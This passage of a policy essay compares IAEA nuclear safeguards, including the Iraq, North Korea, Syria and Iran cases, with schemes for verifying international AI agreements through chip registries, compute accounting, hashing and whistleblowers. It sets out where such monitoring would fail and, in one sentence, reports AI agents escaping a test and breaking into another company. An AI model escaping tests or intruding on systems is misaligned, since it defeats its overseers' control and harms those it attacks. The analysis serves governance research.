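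If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. The outgoing Board chooses the members most advanced in nuclear technology, with a place for each region, and a conference of all IAEA members elects the other 22. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto. When the Board finds that a state has not complied, it calls on the state to correct the violation and reports the violation to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

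The Agency's own penalties are light. It can stop its aid, ask for equipment back and suspend a state's membership rights. Only the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto, can order every country to impose sanctions. Any of the five can therefore block sanctions against an ally, but it cannot by itself stop the Board from declaring that the ally has cheated.

Verification is fairly cheap. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA (2025). *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification, or about €130,000 per location. Voluntary contributions and other funds, some of which the Agency still has to raise,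 would bring its total resources to €758.9 million. The Agency employs about 2,500 people, roughly 300 of them inspectors. Its 180 members froze the budget rather than raising it with inflation, a real-terms cut of 3.8%, even though the Agency was safeguarding a record amount of material.

### Iraq: a failure to detect

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and correctly found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some of them at Tuwaitha, the research centre that the inspectors were visiting. The IAEA discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers. The inspectors also learned that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had planned to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel and build a bomb before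 the IAEA could react, but the war interrupted the plan.

Once the facts were known, governments did act. Under the Security Council's orders, inspectors destroyed the programme's main facilities and removed its weapons-usable material by early 1994.

*Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) treats the system before 1991 as a separate stage. Until then, inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were also complete, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts it declares more, including its uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and lets inspectors visit many other places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles that reveal enrichment years after it stopped. The protocol's main weakness is that it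 is voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can decline it.

Iraq also shows that a correct finding may not persuade a government that has made up its mind. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later and found no such programme.

### North Korea: early detection and a weak response

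North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. It declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's chemical analysis of samples suggested several operations over several years, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the Agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, then announced that it would leave the treaty.

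Detection succeeded in this case, since inspectors exposed a false declaration within months. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in April 1993, but the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. China opposed sanctions, and the American government feared that bombing the reactor would start a war that could kill hundreds of thousands of people in Korea.

A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production under IAEA monitoring for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to the country as one of the Agency's aims.

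### Syria: late detection and no response

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert near Dair Alzour. The IAEA had not known about the building and received details only the following April, when the United States shared its intelligence. By the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused further visits. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a nuclear reactor.

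The Board then found Syria in non-compliance and, over the opposition of Russia and China, referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action. The system failed at both detection and enforcement, though detecting the violation earlier might not have helped when two permanent members were unwilling to act.

Syria agreed to cooperate in 2025, after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief urges countries to recommit to nuclear non-proliferation* (2025). That was 18 years after the bombing. Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025) reports that Grossi listed the renewed inspections in Syria among the challenges facing the non-proliferation system.

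### Iran: good evidence, then none

The IAEA missed the start of Iran's enrichment programme too. An exiled opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002. Inspectors then documented the programme in detail, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council adopted six resolutions on the programme by 2010. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and stricter monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in 2019 and cut back monitoring in 2021.

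Even so, inspectors knew a great deal in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to the 90% usual for weapons, and had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, the stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not cooperated over undeclared material at several sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

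Miles Brundage points out that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country. He argues that governments disagreed instead about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder for inspectors to establish than large-scale enrichment.

Since the bombing, inspectors have known much less. The IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new procedures in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the quarter before the Board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, but it had been unable to check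 Iran's for a year and a half. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with three allies, said the Agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material it had been unable to verify.

Satellite images cannot replace visits by inspectors. Commercial images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first attack, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day of the attack. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

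Iran blames its attackers for the interruption in inspections. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, and objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, which is Iranian state television. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances. The United States, Britain, France and Germany add that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

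Iran's objection to inspections is reasonable for the bombed sites and the uranium stockpile, because a report on where the uranium is would also help an air force target it. The objection is much weaker for facilities whose locations are already well known. Thirteen declared facilities were not hit in the June 2025 strikes, and the ten outside Bushehr were still closed to inspectors in the months before the IAEA's June 2026 report.

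The air strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. They also gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors away from its uranium, and the IAEA can no longer confirm where the uranium is or what condition it is in. A government that expects an attack will hesitate to show inspectors what it most wants to protect, and this could apply equally to data centres.

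## What inspectors could check in AI development

IAEA inspectors track nuclear material because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it. AI inspectors would also need to track something that developers of dangerous models cannot do without and that inspectors can find and count. The usual candidate is compute, which in practice means the chips that supply it.

### Why inspectors would count chips

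Developers need compute, data and algorithms to build a frontier model. Data and algorithms are files that someone can carry on a disk, but the chips that provide the compute fill a large building. For this reason, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting verification with chips.

Very few companies can make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms supply that memory. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record almost every new AI chip. Some of those factories would be in China, which is building up its own chip industry.

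Chips also use a great deal of electricity. Ten thousand H100s, which are widely used AI chips from the American company Nvidia, draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment large enough to show up in satellite images.

If a state puts plutonium in a bomb, the plutonium is missing from the store, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model is still in its rack. The same chip could equally have been used to forecast the weather. In this respect it is more like a centrifuge, which can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Inspectors can learn what a country could do by counting its chips, but to find out what it actually did, they have to check how the chips were used.

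### How many chips a dangerous model needs

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each one does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a chip performs about 3.46 × 10²¹ operations. The number of chips needed for the run is therefore:

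10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000

These chips would draw about 29 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 24,000 American homes. A site of that size is easy to notice, but it would hold only about one in 700 of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the world total at 20.2 million, using data from the research group Epoch AI.

Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If efficiency triples every year, the same model needs 1/27 as many chips after three years, or about 1,070.

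Tripling may be an underestimate. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put the gain at about ten times a year, which would cut the 29,000 chips to 29. Its author, Anson Ho, sees an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Other estimates vary just as widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates about 2.1 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the figure might be 60. It comes from MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence.

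| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Chips needed after three years, for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 3,100 |
| 3 times | Illustration | 1,070 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 29 |
| 50 times | Top of Epoch AI's range | One chip, which would finish in 23 days |
| 60 times | MIRI | One chip, which would finish in 13 days |

An inspectorate that could cope with the figures in the first row of the table would be useless if those in the last row were correct. The evidence for all these figures is poor, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and models can do better on tests than in real work. Ho reports a criticism that one of his earlier estimates may have been up to nine times too fast.

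Efficiency might also improve more slowly under an agreement. Ho believes much of the gain comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain it measured to a few changes that help large training runs more than small ones. If governments stopped training runs from growing and stronger models from appearing, they might therefore slow the progress that makes chips harder to control. Nobody has tested this, and negotiators would be unwise to count on it.

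These figures describe what it takes to match an existing model, but the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run in three years would need 125 times as much compute as today's and would be even easier to find. Inspectors could therefore monitor the largest runs for a long time, but they would find it much harder to stop a particular capability from spreading once someone has developed it.

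### From a chip registry to whistleblowers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into confirming four claims: that a country used its declared chips as it said, that those uses obeyed the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else of importance, and that it has no large secret data centres. A government that meant to cheat would look for the claim inspectors check least well, so the weakest check largely determines how well the scheme works.

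The scheme would begin with a registry recording the serial number, owner and location of each advanced chip, from the factory to the data centre. Companies would have to report every sale or move. New chips would be easy to register because so few factories make them. For chips already in use, governments would have to declare what they and their companies own. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but around a million of the rest. A million chips could carry out about 35 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time. The registry would therefore start with a serious gap, but the gap would matter less as the older chips became obsolete.

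Next, each government would declare its large data centres and what they are used for. Their locations are less sensitive than the models inside them, but a list of sites could still help an enemy choose targets. Iran is reluctant to show inspectors its uranium for much the same reason. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, despite the same risk.

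Inspectors could check the list against satellite images, building permits and electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts are mostly detectable, and they cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 such data centres in the world. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Detection quickly becomes harder below that size, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be the first part of the scheme to fail as dangerous models need fewer chips. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a training run that needs 29,000 chips today will need fewer than 10,000, which draw about 10 megawatts, in less than six months. If efficiency triples each year, reaching that point will take about a year.

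Inspectors would then visit the declared sites to compare serial numbers with the registry, look for signs of tampering, install cameras and confirm that chips declared idle are switched off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

The hardest step is checking what the chips computed. Inspectors could add up the chip time that a data centre's declared jobs should have taken and compare it with the time available, much as nuclear inspectors account for material, and use power meters as a check. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. If inspectors can account for them only to within 5%, about 1.8 million chip-days are uncertain. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days, so the uncertainty equals about 60% of such a run. After a tenfold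 gain in efficiency, it would equal about six runs. A small percentage error is a large absolute amount at this scale, as it is at a large nuclear reprocessing plant, so inspectors would need other evidence too.

Inspectors could use the data that enters and leaves the building as evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a "hash" of all this traffic, which is a short code calculated from the data, together with the time. Anyone who has the data can calculate the code again, but nobody can recover the data from the code. The inspectors would hold only the codes. If they later had questions, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. Another method is to rerun a small part of a declared training run and see whether the result matches.

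People can provide information that instruments miss. An engineer might report a secret project through a confidential channel, inspectors could interview staff, and intelligence agencies would keep watching regardless. Outsiders, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's plant at Natanz and Syria's reactor. But informants are useful only if enough people know about a project and at least one of them is willing to talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that AI systems will take over much of the research, which could leave fewer people with anything to report.

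### Which IAEA tools carry over

Krawec reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each, both for chips and for model development. Krawec also considered how complex a tool would be to build, whether governments would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could be ready.

For example, Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible, because independent researchers could start collecting model announcements, patents and chip shipments without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Developers already publish documents on their models' abilities and risks, and could add incidents and audit results, but they could also stop publishing. A confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre gets a low rating, because it would need an international body with the power to demand it.

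These ratings reflect political obstacles more than technical ones. The inventory is technically simple because a company already knows what hardware it owns, and inspectors would learn far more from it than from a collection of press releases. The tools easiest to introduce are therefore the least likely to reveal a secret project, though inspectors could still compare a public database with a government's declarations.

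Compared part by part, the nuclear system fits AI unevenly.

| Nuclear safeguards | AI equivalent | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Well for counting, badly for showing what happened |
| Significant quantity | Compute needed for a dangerous model | Badly, because the amount keeps falling |
| Declared material and facilities | Declared chips and data centres | Well |
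| Seals and cameras | Seals and cameras on servers | Well for idle chips, less well for busy ones |
| Material balance | Chip time available and chip time declared | Only if measurements are accurate enough |
| Swabs that pick up uranium particles | Records that chips keep of their own activity | Nobody has yet built a system that rivals trust |
| Public information and intelligence | The same | Well |

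Swab sampling is the most important nuclear inspection method that AI inspectors would lack. A finished computation leaves no physical residue for them to collect, so engineers would have to design chips or data centres that keep a record of it.

### What is ready now

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early proposal for creating that trace. During training, each chip holds part of the model in its memory. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software occasionally saves a hash of that part, and the developer keeps a transcript of the whole run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript that explains it, and the inspectors test whether the training it describes would have produced that hash. The design also tracks chips from the factory, so that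 inspectors know which ones to examine.

Inspectors could examine just a sample of chips, because one chip from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. If an owner had 100,000 chips, by Shavit's calculation, inspectors who examined about 60 of them a year would have a 90% chance of catching a run slightly above 10²⁶ FLOP. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they would have to examine about 24,000, because a smaller run leaves traces on far fewer chips.

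Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors worldwide could detect a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. The IAEA had 280 inspectors at the time. The estimate assumed 10 million chips, and there are now about twice as many, so the same method would need roughly 470 inspectors, which is still a small organisation. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would be a bigger problem, because detecting an equally capable model would then take ten times as many inspectors.

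Shavit presented the design as a list of problems to solve. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and inspectors had no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

Two years later, Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification, so that no single technology has to be perfect. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices that either intercept the data chips exchange or measure things such as the chips' power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to check compliance by itself, and a full scheme would use several at once.

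Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready". They think that until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the layers that depend on chips and devices. Some of the security features are already on the market, but probably not in a form that would withstand a government's hackers.

Weak layers can still deter cheating if they are independent. In the earlier example, cheating stopped being worthwhile at a 25% chance of detection. Three independent layers that each caught one violation in ten would be just enough, since 1 − 0.9³ is about 27%. But whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same employees. If a project employs only a few loyal people, both may fail together, and the chance of detection would be lower.

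Harack and colleagues ask which agreements governments could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
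| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the five years would go to building and installing equipment. Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop and deploy monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside chips would take years to spread, because data centres would have to replace their hardware. The "yes" in the fourth row depends on political will, and neither the US nor China has announced a programme on this scale.

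Koopmanschap and Barten at first seem more optimistic. They compared eight proposals and expect that existing ideas are technically sufficient to control chips that inspectors know about and to track new ones. The two studies differ partly because Koopmanschap and Barten allow inspectors to switch off any chips whose work they cannot verify. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming that it is training only permitted models, so a complete halt may be easier to verify than a rule that lets companies continue safely. A halt would also be far more expensive, because the same data centres serve paying customers. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

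*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the strictest form of auditing, which combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three approaches that could support one another: oversight, technical proof, and checks built into infrastructure. They write that the methods "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing. The collaboration between Chinese and Western researchers is encouraging because China's government has never proposed inspection for AI, but their paper does not commit either the Chinese or the US government to anything.

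For now, governments could set up a registry, exchange declarations, admit visitors and protect whistleblowers, but they could not be confident about what a rival's chips were computing.

### Copies and open models

A thief who copies a model's weights can make any number of further copies and, unlike one who steals 8 kg of plutonium, leaves nothing missing. Shavit accepts that people may copy the weights of a forbidden model without anyone noticing. The best response is to catch the training run before it produces a finished model to copy. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could look for undeclared runs that have reached a tenth of it. In the 100-day example, a run passes that point on day 10, which leaves up to 90 days to find and stop it. Shavit's monthly inspections would be frequent enough to fall within that time, but annual ones would not.

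Baker and colleagues suggest that security features and network devices might one day confirm that the weights of permitted models stay encrypted and run only on approved chips, which would be the closest AI equivalent to a sealed container of plutonium.

Open-weight models are a harder case because nobody can recall them, so any check has to come before release. Governments could agree that developers must test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before they publish its weights. Violations would be relatively easy to notice, since the release is public. Inspectors would be more useful for confirming that the company ran the tests properly and on the same model it released.

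Even this would only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, since other developers would eventually reach them with less compute. Baker and colleagues doubt that any scheme could hold these abilities back indefinitely. They see verification as a way to learn what the newest models can do, so that governments can prepare defences before similar models become widespread. A year's warning would let software companies fix many of the flaws that a new hacking model can find. It would help less against biological weapons, because developing and stockpiling new vaccines takes longer than patching software.

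### Capability that comes after training

A model can still improve after its main training run, so a limit on the compute used for that run misses later gains. Limits on plutonium do not have this problem, because the amount needed for a bomb does not depend on what its owner does next.

Inspectors could instead account for everything that large groups of chips do, whether training models or running them, as in the scheme Baker and colleagues designed. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Some draft agreements also set a separate limit for training after the main run. The strictest proposal sets this limit at 10²³ FLOP and would begin monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. At the rate used above, 16 chips would need about 181 days to perform 10²³ operations, so a limit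 on later training would apply to much smaller sites than a limit on frontier runs.

Broader checks are more intrusive. Records of how people use a model include their conversations, which may contain medical or business secrets. A scheme designed for thousands of chips could detect a company running a million agents, but it would still miss a criminal using a dangerous model on a few chips.

### A threshold that keeps falling

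The compute needed for a given AI capability will almost certainly be lower in 2040 than it is today, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be just as useful to a bomb-maker. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

As training becomes more efficient, an agreement could lower its compute threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more small sites. It could also restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines a draft treaty that does this because controlling compute alone would leave developers free to make progress through data and algorithms. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor that compute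 and those people. But they would then be monitoring scientists' ideas as well as machines, and it would be hard to separate forbidden research from ordinary computer science. Governments would probably accept such monitoring only if they were already very frightened.

A more modest answer is to treat inspection as temporary. Five years of effective inspection would give governments that long to do safety research and build better defences. An agreement could say that inspection is temporary and require the parties to review the threshold every few months, since a figure that made sense when they signed might be out of date within a year.

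### Inspecting a model without seeing it

Governments and companies are likely to object first that inspections would expose their secrets. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium without learning how to build a bomb, but the weights and training methods that AI inspectors want to check are also the developer's most valuable secrets. An inspector who left with a copy could give a rival the results of years of work. Some data centres also handle military or intelligence data.

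Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard together. A Chinese company, for example, would first give inspectors a hash of its model and training records, which would commit it to one version without revealing the contents. Later it would send the encrypted files to the centre. Computers there would check that the files match the hash and run tests agreed in advance or supplied secretly by the other side. Only a short answer, such as whether the model passed, would leave the building.

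Parts of this already exist. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Those organisations were on friendly terms, whereas American and Chinese engineers would each have to trust that the other side had hidden nothing in the computers, and nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it. The most promising workaround is to build the monitoring devices with simpler, older types of chip, which both sides could make together or check more easily.

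The centre's security also limits what inspectors can learn. If the centre releases only "pass" or "fail", they may be unable to investigate a strange result, but each answer to a follow-up question may reveal a little more about the model. The two governments would have to agree in advance how many questions inspectors could ask and who could approve more.

American and Chinese engineers could try the idea before there is an agreement to verify. They could build a small test centre, load it with an open-weight model that contains no secrets, and invite each other's specialists to break in. A failure would do little harm, and they could fix its causes before anyone entrusted the centre with a frontier model.

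## Who would belong, who would decide and how rules would be enforced

If American and Chinese engineers built a test centre together, someone would still have to decide which models it examined, who saw the results and what happened to a country whose model failed. Companies, academics and campaigners have proposed several international bodies that could make these decisions.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an authority that could inspect the most capable systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four institutions, including one that would set safety standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation to certify countries. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single laboratory with a monopoly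 on advanced AI. The most far-reaching plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2026 OpenAI also supported a looser body led by the United States.

| Blueprint | Members | Who decides | Main powers | Penalties |
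|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's authority (2023) | Not specified | Not specified | Inspect and audit projects above a threshold, limit their release | Not specified |
| OpenAI's US-led body (2026) | Governments, including China | The United States leads | Set standards, assess risks | Loss of access to the technology |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (2023) | All countries or a smaller club | Left open | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor them | Possibly loss of AI, computing power or markets |
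| International AI Organization (2023) | Any country that seeks a certificate | A board of leading AI states, other states and experts | Certify national regulation | Loss of markets and chip supplies |
| MAGIC (2023) | Open to all, perhaps led by the US and China | Many countries join the ban, few join the research | Sole right to build advanced AI | Export controls |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | All countries if possible | A US–China council, with a veto for each | Ban large training runs, track chips, restrict research | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage or force |

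Most of these authors write more about the body's powers than about its voting rules, although a government deciding whether to join would probably look at the voting rules first.

### From an inspectorate to an American-led forum

Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would not regulate smaller models and would let each country decide what an AI may say, which would suit the Chinese government. They also suggested that governments could merge the leading projects or agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

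Within weeks, António Guterres backed the idea of an agency. But only governments can create one, and in 2024 the advisory body he had appointed decided not to recommend one yet. It instead proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and the General Assembly created both in 2025.

Writing for the British think tank Chatham House, security researchers Afina and Lewis (2023) objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons do. They also thought software too intangible to contain. They preferred an agency that gathers evidence, like the climate panel, or one that regularly revises technical rules, like the UN's telecommunications agency.

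The argument about evidence was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Now that AI agents have escaped a test and broken into another company, a government can want inspections without believing that AI could cause human extinction. The argument about software still applies to models that anyone can download, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which inspectors can find. The UN panel now does much of the work that Afina and Lewis wanted, but it depends on what companies choose to disclose, which is a reason to give some agency the right to ask for more.

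Altman repeated his call at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He wanted the new body to coordinate risk assessment and transparency (Kalak, *Sam Altman called for the creation of an "IAEA for artificial intelligence"*, 2026). On 13 May, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the United States should use its lead in AI to create a global body with China as a member (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) says the body would probably work on safety benchmarks, share information about vulnerabilities and coordinate on risky uses of AI.

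In July, Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) calls enforcement the open question.

The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 could have restricted OpenAI itself, whereas the forum it proposed in 2026 would mainly set standards and distribute access to products that OpenAI sells. The change is convenient for the company, but it is also realistic. The Trump administration opposes global rules that could constrain American companies, and it can more easily accept a forum led by the United States than an inspectorate it cannot control.

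The same feature makes the forum harder for China to join, since Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel. Joint American and Chinese chairs would help, and Washington would give up little if each country kept control of its own laws. Members would also want assurance that they would keep their access to AI models. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. A country that had joined the forum to use such models would have lost access to them even if it had followed every rule.

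### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

Ho and colleagues, who include Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, propose dividing the work among four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement, as the UN panel now tries to do. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor the results. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop AI for countries that private companies serve badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the chips and models they need for safety work.

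*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) identifies serious weaknesses in the bodies it proposes. The Frontier AI Collaborative might spread dangerous technology along with useful tools, and the AI Safety Project might draw scarce experts away from the companies where they can study the newest models. The governance organisation might write standards too slowly. Dividing the work would at least keep one body's failure from stopping the others. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected several overlapping institutions rather than a single agency, and that is what has emerged. But none of the existing bodies inspects AI developers or enforces limits on them.

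Trager and colleagues propose a way to enforce standards without a powerful inspectorate. Their International AI Organization would certify countries that license their frontier models, AI companies and large data centres, and whose regulators enforce the licences. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

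Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits countries. The United States can ban a country's airlines if that country falls short of the standards, and China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the agency's minimum standards. Both governments use their own laws to enforce common rules, and neither has to let foreign inspectors into its aircraft factories.

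The same arrangement would protect AI companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues worry that an international inspectorate would spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, and note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. But if American officials inspect American companies and Chinese officials inspect Chinese ones, the system will not catch a government that is breaking the rules. It also covers only civilian AI. For both reasons, it is better suited to dealing with careless companies than with a race between two governments.

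### A joint laboratory

Another approach is for rivals to build the most dangerous systems only in a joint project. Wasil describes two versions. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed an "Island", a highly secure laboratory where countries would study superintelligence together. Demis Hassabis has supported a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, which would operate during the last few years before AGI.

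Under MAGIC, a more detailed plan of this kind, member countries would order cloud-computing companies to block any outside training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and try to make provably safe ones that are equally capable. It would move on to more powerful systems only if it succeeded. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries. *Taking control* (2023) adds a lower threshold, above which an outside developer would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risks were acceptable.

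CERN's success is poor evidence that rival countries could run a secret laboratory like MAGIC together. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. MAGIC would isolate its computers from the internet, threaten scientists with prison for leaking secrets, and check research before sharing it, even with member countries. If a member withdrew, its scientists would also take home much of what they had learned, whatever their contracts said.

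A monopoly would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Hausenloy and colleagues propose sharing the benefits fairly, but a fair share of the profits would not give recipients control over the technology. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would make it harder for one director to seize control but easier for a spy to get in.

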